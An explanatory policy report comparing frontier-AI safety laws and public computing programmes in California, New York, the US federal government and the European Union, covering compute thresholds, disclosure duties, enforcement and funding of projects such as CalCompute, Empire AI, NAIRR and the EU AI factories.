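California and New York each have a safety law for developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and a public computing project for researchers. California put both in a single law, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York funded its cluster, Empire AI, in its 2024 budget and passed its safety law, the RAISE Act, more than a year later. Researchers in New York have been running jobs on Empire AI since late 2024. As of mid-2026, California's CalCompute appeared to have received no money, and nobody had appointed the people who are supposed to plan it.

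### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

The expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto reported in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group endorsed no particular bill, but recommended that companies disclose what they do about risk and that the state check. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, summed up this approach as "trust, but verify". Wiener wrote much of it into SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

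| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold | Training compute worth over $100 million | Developer's annual revenue over $500 million, for the main duties |
| Before training | Safeguards, shutdown capability, published protocol | No separate duty |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
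| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 per cent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Cloud operators | Must check large customers | No rule |
| CalCompute | A 14-member consortium plans it, if the state provides money | The same |

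The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. Developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before are "large" and have most of the duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This is the risk of a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes control, and which causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of property damage. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

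Smaller frontier developers have far fewer duties. They must publish a short notice for each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. All frontier developers must leave safety staff free to report dangers, but the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties only from the large ones.

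SB 53 does not stop a company from training or releasing a model unless the company has promised not to in its own framework, and the penalty for breaking that promise is at most $1 million. Wiener also dropped the customer checks, the only part of SB 1047 that tracked compute. SB 53 therefore restricts very little in the usual sense. It has no shutdown duty or ban on risky releases, which removes the main objection of developers who publish their weights.

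A university that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it probably does not become a frontier developer, even though the law adds later fine-tuning to the original training run when counting a model's compute. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used", and the university has used very little. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still wanted the law to state explicitly that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified. They asked for this in a joint letter that the Assembly committee quotes, but the legislature did not add it.

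In the same letter, the business groups attacked the revenue test, and on this point Newsom's experts agreed with them. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because a small firm can build a powerful model (they cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer) and a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting. The legislature still raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the committee says were meant to answer opponents. Although the groups wanted the law to cover fewer practices, removing the revenue test would in effect have extended it to more companies by putting smaller frontier developers under the full set of duties, which start-ups had feared from SB 1047.

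### Support for the second attempt

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Senate passed its version 37 to 0. Anthropic, which had come round to SB 1047 late, endorsed SB 53, arguing that it made practices the big laboratories already followed mandatory, so that none of them could quietly drop them. The University of California, which would host CalCompute, registered its support, as did the state's labour federation and many AI safety and child protection groups.

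Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another industry lobby, said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it further. The committee quotes no arguments about the public cluster from either side. Anthropic's letter is about disclosure, and the business letter is about scope, trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines.

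Wiener's office promoted the cluster as an "industrial policy for AI" that would provide infrastructure for start-ups and researchers. The Assembly committee tied it more closely to the safety half of the bill, arguing that universities normally study whether a new technology is safe but need far more computing power than they have to do so for frontier models.

### A consortium that does not yet exist

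The CalCompute part of SB 53 became section 11546.8 of California's Government Code. It revives the 14-member consortium from SB 1047. The secretary of the Government Operations Agency appoints eight academics and technical experts, the Speaker of the Assembly appoints three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three ethicists and public interest advocates. This gives people who worry about the power of AI companies a formal role in designing the cluster but not in running it, because the consortium dissolves once it delivers its report.

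The report is due on 1 January 2027. It must cover the cluster's cost, its funding and who may use it, survey California's existing computing infrastructure, and recommend who should govern CalCompute and what role the state's existing public employees should have. Even if it partners with a technology company, CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted" platform, a phrase carried over from SB 1047. If the cluster is established within the University of California, the university may accept private donations for it.

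Like the earlier bill, SB 53 appropriated no money, and the section creating the consortium "shall become operative only upon an appropriation" in a budget act or another measure. Until the legislature provides money, the consortium does not legally exist, the secretary and the legislative leaders have no members to appoint, and the deadline has no force. If the money came in 2027, the deadline would already have passed, and the legislature would presumably have to set a new one.

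The sponsors described this arrangement more generously. The Economic Security Project wrote in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) that the law "creates CalCompute". Teri Olle, who directs its California branch, said that "we have an investment in the computing power" that future innovations will need, although there was no investment. In his statement to the Assembly committee, Wiener more accurately described only "a process to create" a cluster.

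### Whether the money came

SB 53 became law three months after California settled its 2025 budget, so the first regular chance to fund the consortium was the June 2026 budget. In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, said the consortium "has not yet been appointed" and could not be until the legislature appropriated funds. The coalition was already inviting people to apply for nomination to the consortium's seats.

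The budget papers give no sign that this changed. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists five Government Operations Agency items for a vote at the end of May: an education laboratory, a civil rights office, two parts of a federal student grant programme and data sharing. The committee's summary of the final budget, *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), mentions neither CalCompute nor SB 53. A summary of a $351.7 billion budget could omit an item as small as the travel expenses of 14 volunteers, and a companion bill could include a small sum. But if the legislature had funded the project, the project's campaigners would probably have announced it. Most likely, California had appropriated nothing and appointed no one when the new financial year began in July 2026.

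Legislative leaders had promised "no new major ongoing commitments" that year, the state was trying to halve a long-term deficit, and most of the budget debate was about health care and housing. The tight budget is enough to explain why California did not buy a cluster, but not why the consortium went unfunded, since its members are unpaid and a planning report would cost very little compared with other items in the same budget. The legislature found $10 million a year for local journalism and extended a tax credit for businesses that invest in California at $180 million a year, enough each year to buy more than 5,000 H100s at their 2022 price.

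The state was also willing to spend on using AI. StateScoop reported a $560,000 budget item to help procurement staff with work that included buying generative AI. But neither the governor nor legislative leaders seem to have cared enough about CalCompute to even start planning it.

### The other CalCompute

The gap has caused some confusion over names. The non-profit coalition behind the californiacompute website also goes by UC CalCompute Coalition, and in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back small projects, it calls itself CalCompute. The coalition acknowledges in the appeal that it is not a government agency, but it refers to "our report", due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, and claims a "mandate" to write it.

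Section 11546.8 assigns that task to the state's consortium, and a private report would not fulfil it. The non-profit plans to map the existing clusters at the University of California and the national laboratories, work out when owning chips becomes cheaper than renting them, and propose safeguards against misuse of the public cluster. Legislators could still use its report if they ever fund the official version. The group asked for only $3,700 for language models and $10,000 for computing time, which would rent one H100 for about ten weeks at $5.60 an hour.

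### What California's universities are doing instead

Public universities in California have been looking for other ways to get AI capacity. *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (CalMatters, 2026) describes a proposal from the state's community colleges for $21 million to build a more independent AI network. The University of California (UC) is considering something similar, and California State University has held early talks with both about collaborating. UC San Diego already runs its own system, TritonGPT, and has helped UC Berkeley and UC Merced build theirs.

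These projects mostly give students and staff a cheaper and more private alternative to commercial chatbots. CalCompute is meant for research, including research on large models, so campus chatbots do not replace it. The campus systems are built on open-weight models that companies have trained, including China's DeepSeek and Kimi. Public AI in California therefore depends on the supply of open weights that critics of SB 1047 wanted to protect.

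The universities are also still large customers of the AI companies. California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million that run until 2029, more than twice what the community colleges are asking for. Craig Hayward, an adviser to the community colleges, concedes that university-built systems are less intuitive and require better prompts. Administrators who can buy a finished product for every student may feel little urgency about a public cluster.

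### Empire AI

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and the legislature funded it that spring in the state budget. Her office put the total at more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from the founding institutions and private donors. The founders were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state's two public university systems (SUNY and CUNY) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, also donated. In 2025 the state added money and the consortium admitted the University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and Mount Sinai's medical school, which brought the total above $500 million.

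The machines are at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus. The first, called Alpha, has about 100 H100s and began operating in autumn 2024, roughly half a year after the budget passed. The Simons Foundation helped get it running. In 2025 Hochul announced a successor, Beta, with about 11 times Alpha's training performance, and the state plans a permanent data centre for later machines.

Alpha is large for a university department but tiny for a frontier company. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 100 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in three months, enough to train a typical open-weight model of a few years ago. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take them more than a century, and would take Beta about ten years even if it had no other users.

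Researchers and students at Empire AI's member institutions can use its machines, but a start-up or a lecturer at a private college outside the consortium has no direct claim on them. Wiener, by contrast, promised CalCompute to start-ups as well as researchers. Empire AI's members are mostly rich by academic standards, though including SUNY and CUNY, with their hundreds of thousands of students, makes the scheme more equal than a consortium of private universities would be. The universities run it, and no law reserves seats for labour or consumer groups.

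### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, with no provision for public compute. In that form it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as cheaper models trained to imitate them, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on such training. It barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. While Hochul was still deciding on the bill, the Assembly committee in California compared it with California's and noted that New York gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

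Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and they enacted the amendments early in 2026. The amended act follows SB 53 in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold, and no longer bans releases. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal news service Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

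The June 2025 version also had an exemption that SB 53 lacks. Accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers "to the extent" that they were doing academic research, so the law would still have covered their commercial projects. A revenue test alone would not exclude large universities. Columbia, Cornell and New York University each take in billions of dollars a year, mostly from hospitals, tuition and research grants, and the University of California takes in tens of billions. A campus laboratory in California that crossed the 10^26 threshold could therefore face the same duties as OpenAI, even for academic research.

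The question has no practical effect yet, because no university has the machines. That could change if governments build clusters large enough for serious work on frontier models, as the Assembly committee wanted from CalCompute, or if legislators lower the threshold. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, although only the legislature can act on its advice. An express exemption would be easy to write and would settle the question in advance. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might object that training a dangerous model on a campus doesn't make it safer, which is a fair reason to keep requiring incident reports even from exempt universities.

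### Why New York has a cluster and California does not

Tying CalCompute to a safety bill probably delayed it by a year in which it would have made no progress anyway, for lack of funding. Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 stopped the first CalCompute along with the rest of the bill, whereas Hochul could rewrite the RAISE Act without putting Empire AI at risk, since its funding was already law. But SB 1047 contained the same funding clause as SB 53, so even if Newsom had signed it, the consortium would still have had to wait for an appropriation. The appropriation that SB 53 needed did not come even after the safety rules had passed.

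How each project became law seems to matter more. Empire AI was a governor's proposal in a budget, so the authority to build it came with the money. CalCompute was a senator's proposal in a policy bill, and the funding clause let Newsom sign it without spending anything. California could still have made a separate budget request afterwards. Wiener could win votes for a bill, but a new programme usually needs the governor's backing to get into the budget, and Newsom had been interested in SB 53 for its safety rules.

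Donors also made a difference. New York's plan included private money and university contributions from its first announcement, which let the state present its share as one half of a partnership and helped the consortium open a small machine before any permanent building existed. California's law permits donations only once CalCompute has a home at the University of California, and the consortium has to recommend the arrangements first. No large donor has publicly come forward. California has plenty of rich people interested in computing, but many of them have stakes in the cloud and AI companies that a public cluster would compete with.

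Empire AI has also had since 2024 to grow, while SB 53 has been through one regular budget, in a year when California was looking for savings. New York had a regional motive as well, since Hochul presented the project partly as investment in Buffalo, a former industrial city. With only two states and so many differences between them, it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed to the outcomes. The next test for CalCompute comes in January 2027, when Newsom's successor takes office and has to propose a budget.

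## The US federal reporting threshold and the National AI Research Resource

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. It also started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing time, data and models for US researchers. SB 1047 and the later state laws took their threshold of 10^26 operations from the order. The federal reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months, because President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NAIRR continued, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it, gave it a long-term operations centre.

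### What the order required

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. His order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, explain how they protected model weights from theft, and share their safety test results. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, those results had to cover dangers such as a model helping with biological weapons or copying itself.

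The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Anyone who owned or acquired a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre also had to report its location and computing power. Biden's numbers were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

The order did not require a licence or ban any training, so a company that had reported a run could go ahead with it. The low biological threshold partly addressed the objection that Newsom later raised against SB 1047, that small specialised models can be dangerous too. A university cluster could also reach that threshold, but the duty to report models applied to "companies", so a university training a biological model would probably not have had to report it. The duty to report clusters applied to any organisation, though no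 university had a machine anywhere near the reporting size.

Biden based the customer checks on separate emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a model above the threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to verify their customers' names, addresses and means of payment. Unlike SB 1047's checks, which would have applied to large customers of any nationality, the federal identity checks applied only to foreigners but covered accounts of every size unless the department made an exception. A small laboratory in Nairobi that rented a few chips from a reseller would therefore have had to prove its identity.

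The order's provisions on access to compute were in a separate part, on innovation and competition. They gave NSF 90 days to launch the NAIRR pilot and required other agencies to list the computers and data they could contribute. Biden also told agencies to address the "concentrated control of key inputs" to AI, which is close to the argument that Economic Security California Action made for CalCompute. Because a president cannot appropriate money, the pilot had to rely on machines that agencies already paid for and on what companies chose to donate.

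Few of the restrictions took full effect. The Commerce Department demanded some information from developers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished that rule or the one on cloud customers when Trump took office. Grok-3, the first model thought to have passed the threshold, came out a month after Trump revoked the order, although developers should already have had to report plans for training runs of that size.

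### How researchers get time on NAIRR

The pilot opened in January 2024. Researchers apply for an allocation, which gives them the right to use certain machines or models for a limited time but provides no cash. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), published by the grant-writing software company Granted AI, describes the procedure. Applicants submit a form and a three-page description through a website. Reviewers decide monthly, and a request that arrives by the 15th gets an answer by the end of the following month. A start-up allocation lasts about three months and lets a team test its code, while a full research allocation lasts about a year.

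Teachers and researchers at American universities can apply, as can non-profits, public agencies, and small companies that hold federal grants. Graduate students need a letter from a supervisor. Users must publish their results, and NSF posts their names and project summaries online. These rules exclude most commercial work. They also exclude start-ups without a federal grant, a group that CalCompute's sponsors had wanted to serve.

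NSF chose the first 35 projects in 2024. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that 27 ran on NSF-funded systems and eight on systems supported by the Department of Energy. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported that by 2025 the pilot had reached more than 400 teams, with 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners contributing. In September 2026 NSF counted over 800 projects. Granted AI's figure of about 900 also includes educators.

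Granted AI puts NAIRR's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second. If that figure uses the same number format as the H100's peak speed, it equals about 3,800 H100s, roughly 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. All of NAIRR's machines, running a single job at 30 per cent of peak, would need almost three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The order's reporting threshold for a single cluster was about 26 times NAIRR's total capacity. The order's reporting rules and its provisions for NAIRR therefore affected almost entirely different people.

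Individual users get only a small part of this capacity. Nvidia's contribution gives a project at least four of its DGX servers for a month or more. Four servers with eight H100s each would provide about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP a month, a four-thousandth of the reporting threshold. A few selected teams can use thousands of newer Nvidia chips, enough for serious work on large models, at a national facility that NSF is building in Texas.

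It is hard to say how much demand the pilot left unmet. NSF says the pilot demonstrated demand, but its announcement doesn't say how many requests reviewers refused or cut down. In a copy of the pilot's call for proposals on Granted AI, NSF said it would accept requests until the programme ended or it had committed all the resources, so it expected that they might run out. The blog calls 900 teams a "rounding error" next to the number of researchers NSF funds. It also argues that the real shortage was of help, because people at smaller universities had no support desk and did not know whether the resource would last. That is plausible for beginners but less convincing for anyone who wants to train a large model, given the capacity above.

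### The CREATE AI Act and the money

Congress ordered planning for NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, well before compute thresholds became a political issue. The resulting task force reported in January 2023 and recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. That summer, Democrats and Republicans in both chambers introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR by law and have an outside organisation run it under NSF oversight. The bill contained no safety rules for developers. Committees in both chambers approved versions of it in 2024, but neither chamber passed it before the session ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025.

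NSF eventually made NAIRR permanent without waiting for Congress. In its 2026 evaluation plan, NSF expected to complete the pilot that January and then study its results, but the pilot continued. On 1 September, NSF announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run NAIRR's operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will manage a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the public and private providers. The announcement mentions no new law, which suggests that the CREATE AI Act had still not passed.

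The award is a little over 1 per cent of what the task force requested, although that figure included buying machines. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award covers operations and coordination but not research or buying infrastructure. A related NSF programme offers about $100 million for regional AI hubs and also expects hub members to supply the compute. The "permanent" NAIRR therefore has staff for five years, but its capacity still depends on other budgets and on donors.

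Those budgets are insecure. The Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's total budget by 53 per cent for 2027, Eos reported, though Congress makes the final decision. According to Granted AI, NSF has also ended many research grants and cut the number of new graduate fellowships from nearly 2,600 to 1,500. A university that can now get computing time with a three-page request may therefore have nobody to use it.

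### Does public compute subsidise the cloud companies?

AI Now and Data & Society, two New York institutes that study the social effects of technology, objected to NAIRR in 2021, while the task force was still designing it. Because a few companies own most of the large-scale compute, the institutes expected a national resource to rent it from them. Public money would then strengthen the same companies whose dominance NAIRR was supposed to reduce, and researchers would come to depend on their tools. The institutes also questioned whether more compute makes AI more democratic, since researchers with more chips still have no say over what the companies build. They wanted the government to consider other ways of supporting AI research, including research on AI's harms.

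In response, the task force proposed drawing on many public and private providers under an independent operator. Supporters of NAIRR could add Marciniak's point that academics need large machines to test the companies' claims. AI Now and Data & Society might accept this and still object to who supplies the machines.

The pilot only partly supports the objection, and the worry about dependence has held up better than the worry about subsidy. Most of the first 35 projects ran on publicly funded supercomputers, and the private partners contributed resources instead of selling them, so the pilot sent them little public money. But some public money did help their products spread. *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant* (Smith, 2024) reports that in late 2024 NSF paid the San Diego centre to provide technical support to research groups using Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Public ownership does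 not remove the dependence on private companies, because the government buys the chips for its supercomputers from the same few designers.

Donated credits are also less dependable than purchased ones, because a donor can leave when the agreement ends, whereas a company that sells computing time has a contract to fulfil. Renting would send more public money to the cloud firms, but it would give NAIRR a firmer claim on the machines.

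### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, along with many other orders, on his first day back in office. The reporting duty depended on the order's instruction to the Commerce Department, which had no finished rule to enforce once that instruction was gone. NSF had already carried out its instruction by starting the NAIRR pilot. Its partners had promised resources, and the agency did not need a presidential order to support research computing. Nothing in the order made the reporting threshold and NAIRR depend on each other, so the new administration could drop the threshold without changing NAIRR.

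The reporting requirement and NAIRR also differed politically. The companies that had to report were few, rich and well connected, and many disliked the prospect of federal rules. NAIRR had users in all 50 states and backers in both parties, and technology companies took part voluntarily. It also cost too little to be an obvious target for budget cuts.

A House Republican Policy Committee memo lists three steps the administration took in 2025: an order in January against "burdensome requirements" on AI, the AI Action Plan in July, and a new science programme, the Genesis Mission, in November. The Action Plan kept the part of Biden's policy that widened access to compute. It recommended working with technology companies to give researchers more compute through NAIRR, and building a small permanent organisation to run it. NSF invited bids for the NAIRR operations centre that year. The plan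 did not restore the reporting threshold, but it recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

Federal oversight later returned in a voluntary form. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the Federal Register. Developers may then choose to give the government access to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as stopping short of licensing or required clearance. In September 2026 Trump and several AI executives signed an accord that relies on outside auditors and internal controls and also has no mandatory rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*.

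NAIRR, which gives researchers access to compute, outlasted the federal reporting requirement for American AI developers. Federal controls on chip exports followed a separate course, and California and New York had to write the 10^26 threshold into their own laws. Including NAIRR in Executive Order 14110 brought no lasting benefit to people who supported the order for its safety rules, and researchers who wanted compute lost nothing when those rules ended.

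### The Genesis Mission and its credits

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI research platform. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. By then the department and its partners had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Applicants wanted research money as well as compute, so the number of applications is a poor measure of demand for compute alone.

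On 8 October 2026, at a science summit in Washington, the White House announced that eleven companies had pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits and science tools. According to The Vanguard USA, Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD half that amount and OpenAI $200 million. Google and Anthropic each put in $150 million. The other six companies pledged less, with $100 million apiece from Emerald AI and AMP and $50 million apiece from Micron, Crusoe, Armada and Amazon Web Services (AWS). None of this is cash for the government to spend. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Amazon made pledges, which together make up a twelfth of the total.

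The White House says the credits and tools will support more than 15 federal agencies through the Genesis Mission Consortium, a group of agencies, national laboratories and companies. AWS has given the clearest terms. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that it will provide up to $50 million over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners. The agencies and partners must propose projects that match federal priorities, and AWS will apply the credits to existing contracts. At $5.60 an hour for an H100, the full amount would pay for about 340 chips running continuously for three years.

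Nvidia's $1 billion pledge is the largest, but only part of it may reach scientists as computing time. The company plans to spread the money over five years and divide it among universities, quantum computing and cloud companies that serve the government. Its press release does not include the amount each will receive (NVIDIA, 2026).

According to The Vanguard USA, the White House fact sheet gives no overall delivery period, no breakdown by agency and no method for calculating the dollar values. The method matters because a credit costs the company less than its list price, and software can cost almost nothing to copy. It is also unclear how the companies will set aside capacity for scientists when paying customers want the same chips, The Straits Times notes. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) had already announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, which the October total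 may or may not include. By late November the White House science office had listed no further release about the credits.

Access to Genesis is narrower than access to NAIRR in some respects. NAIRR accepts open research on almost any subject, even from a single graduate student, while Genesis funds work on challenges that the government selects. Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, says in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) that the government ended a programme that funded his work. He then won Genesis money because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes, an option that a biologist who does not use AI would not have had.

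AI Now and Data & Society's objection fits Genesis better than it fits the NAIRR pilot. Large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for one $293 million funding round, and companies outnumbered universities in the first 278 awards, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Lilly (2026) argues in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that Nvidia also gains future customers, because scientists will build their work on its chips and software. The companies do give up revenue, since they could sell much of that computing time at high prices. But a research group that builds a project on AWS credits will have to pay Amazon, find another donor or move its work elsewhere when the credits run out.

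## The European Union's compute threshold and public AI factories

The European Union regulates some AI models according to their training compute and runs a large programme of public compute. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as carrying "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer takes on extra duties. The Union and its member states also finance 19 "AI factories", where researchers and small companies can use supercomputers, and plan up to seven much larger "gigafactories". By December 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, had started to enforce the threshold rule but was still collecting bids for the gigafactories.

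The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones. Models trained on Europe's public machines are already getting close to it.

### How the presumption works

The systemic-risk category covers models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before a model exists, so legislators used compute as a stand-in. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its cumulative training compute, including later rounds of training, exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

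The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must then weigh criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. This partly answers Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too. AlphaFold 2 would still be excluded, because the category covers only general-purpose models.

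A developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, developers set aside compute well before training starts, so they usually know early that they will reach the threshold. The AI Office can therefore hear of a model before anyone has trained it, but the developer doesn't need the Office's permission to go ahead.

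A developer can contest the presumption by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer submits these arguments with its notification, and if the Commission rejects them, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. A developer whose training method was inefficient or whose model performed poorly would have the best case.

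Legislators expected the threshold to change. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it, but these do not clearly call for either a higher or a lower number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but it should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but it was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026, a year after Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above that level.

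### The duties and the open-source exemption

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market (a "provider" in the Act) must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Above the threshold, the provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

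Open-source developers below the threshold have fewer duties. If they publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, they don't have to provide technical documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. Many open-weight models don't qualify. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires very large companies to ask for permission, and the Commission's guidelines rule out restrictions of that kind.

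The open-source exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model crosses the threshold goes from two main duties to the full list, and some of the new duties suit open models badly. Since nobody can recall published weights, the developer has to do nearly all of its risk reduction before release. The Act doesn't ban publishing the weights of such models, so the practical effect depends on how much caution the AI Office demands.

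### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $66 million at $5.60 an hour for an H100. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the threshold instead, or about $17 million of compute.

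A start-up that spends thousands of euros on fine-tuning therefore falls far short of triggering the systemic-risk duties. The rule also leaves a gap, because someone can remove a model's safety training at very little cost without becoming a new provider. The original provider has to anticipate such changes in its risk assessment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). SB 53, by comparison, gives California no power to keep a model off the market.

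The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

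The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish a summary does not depend on the compute threshold, and it also applies to open-source developers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

### The AI factories

The European Union and participating countries buy and run supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its AI factories combine access to these machines with technical advice. In July 2026, EuroHPC counted 19 factories, 13 smaller outposts that help small companies for free, and 12 supercomputers, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

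Small firms, start-ups and beginners can apply for "playground" access, which EuroHPC grants first come, first served, within two working days (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*). The US NAIRR is slower and excludes start-ups without a federal grant. Larger European projects must apply through competitive calls, which are also open to universities.

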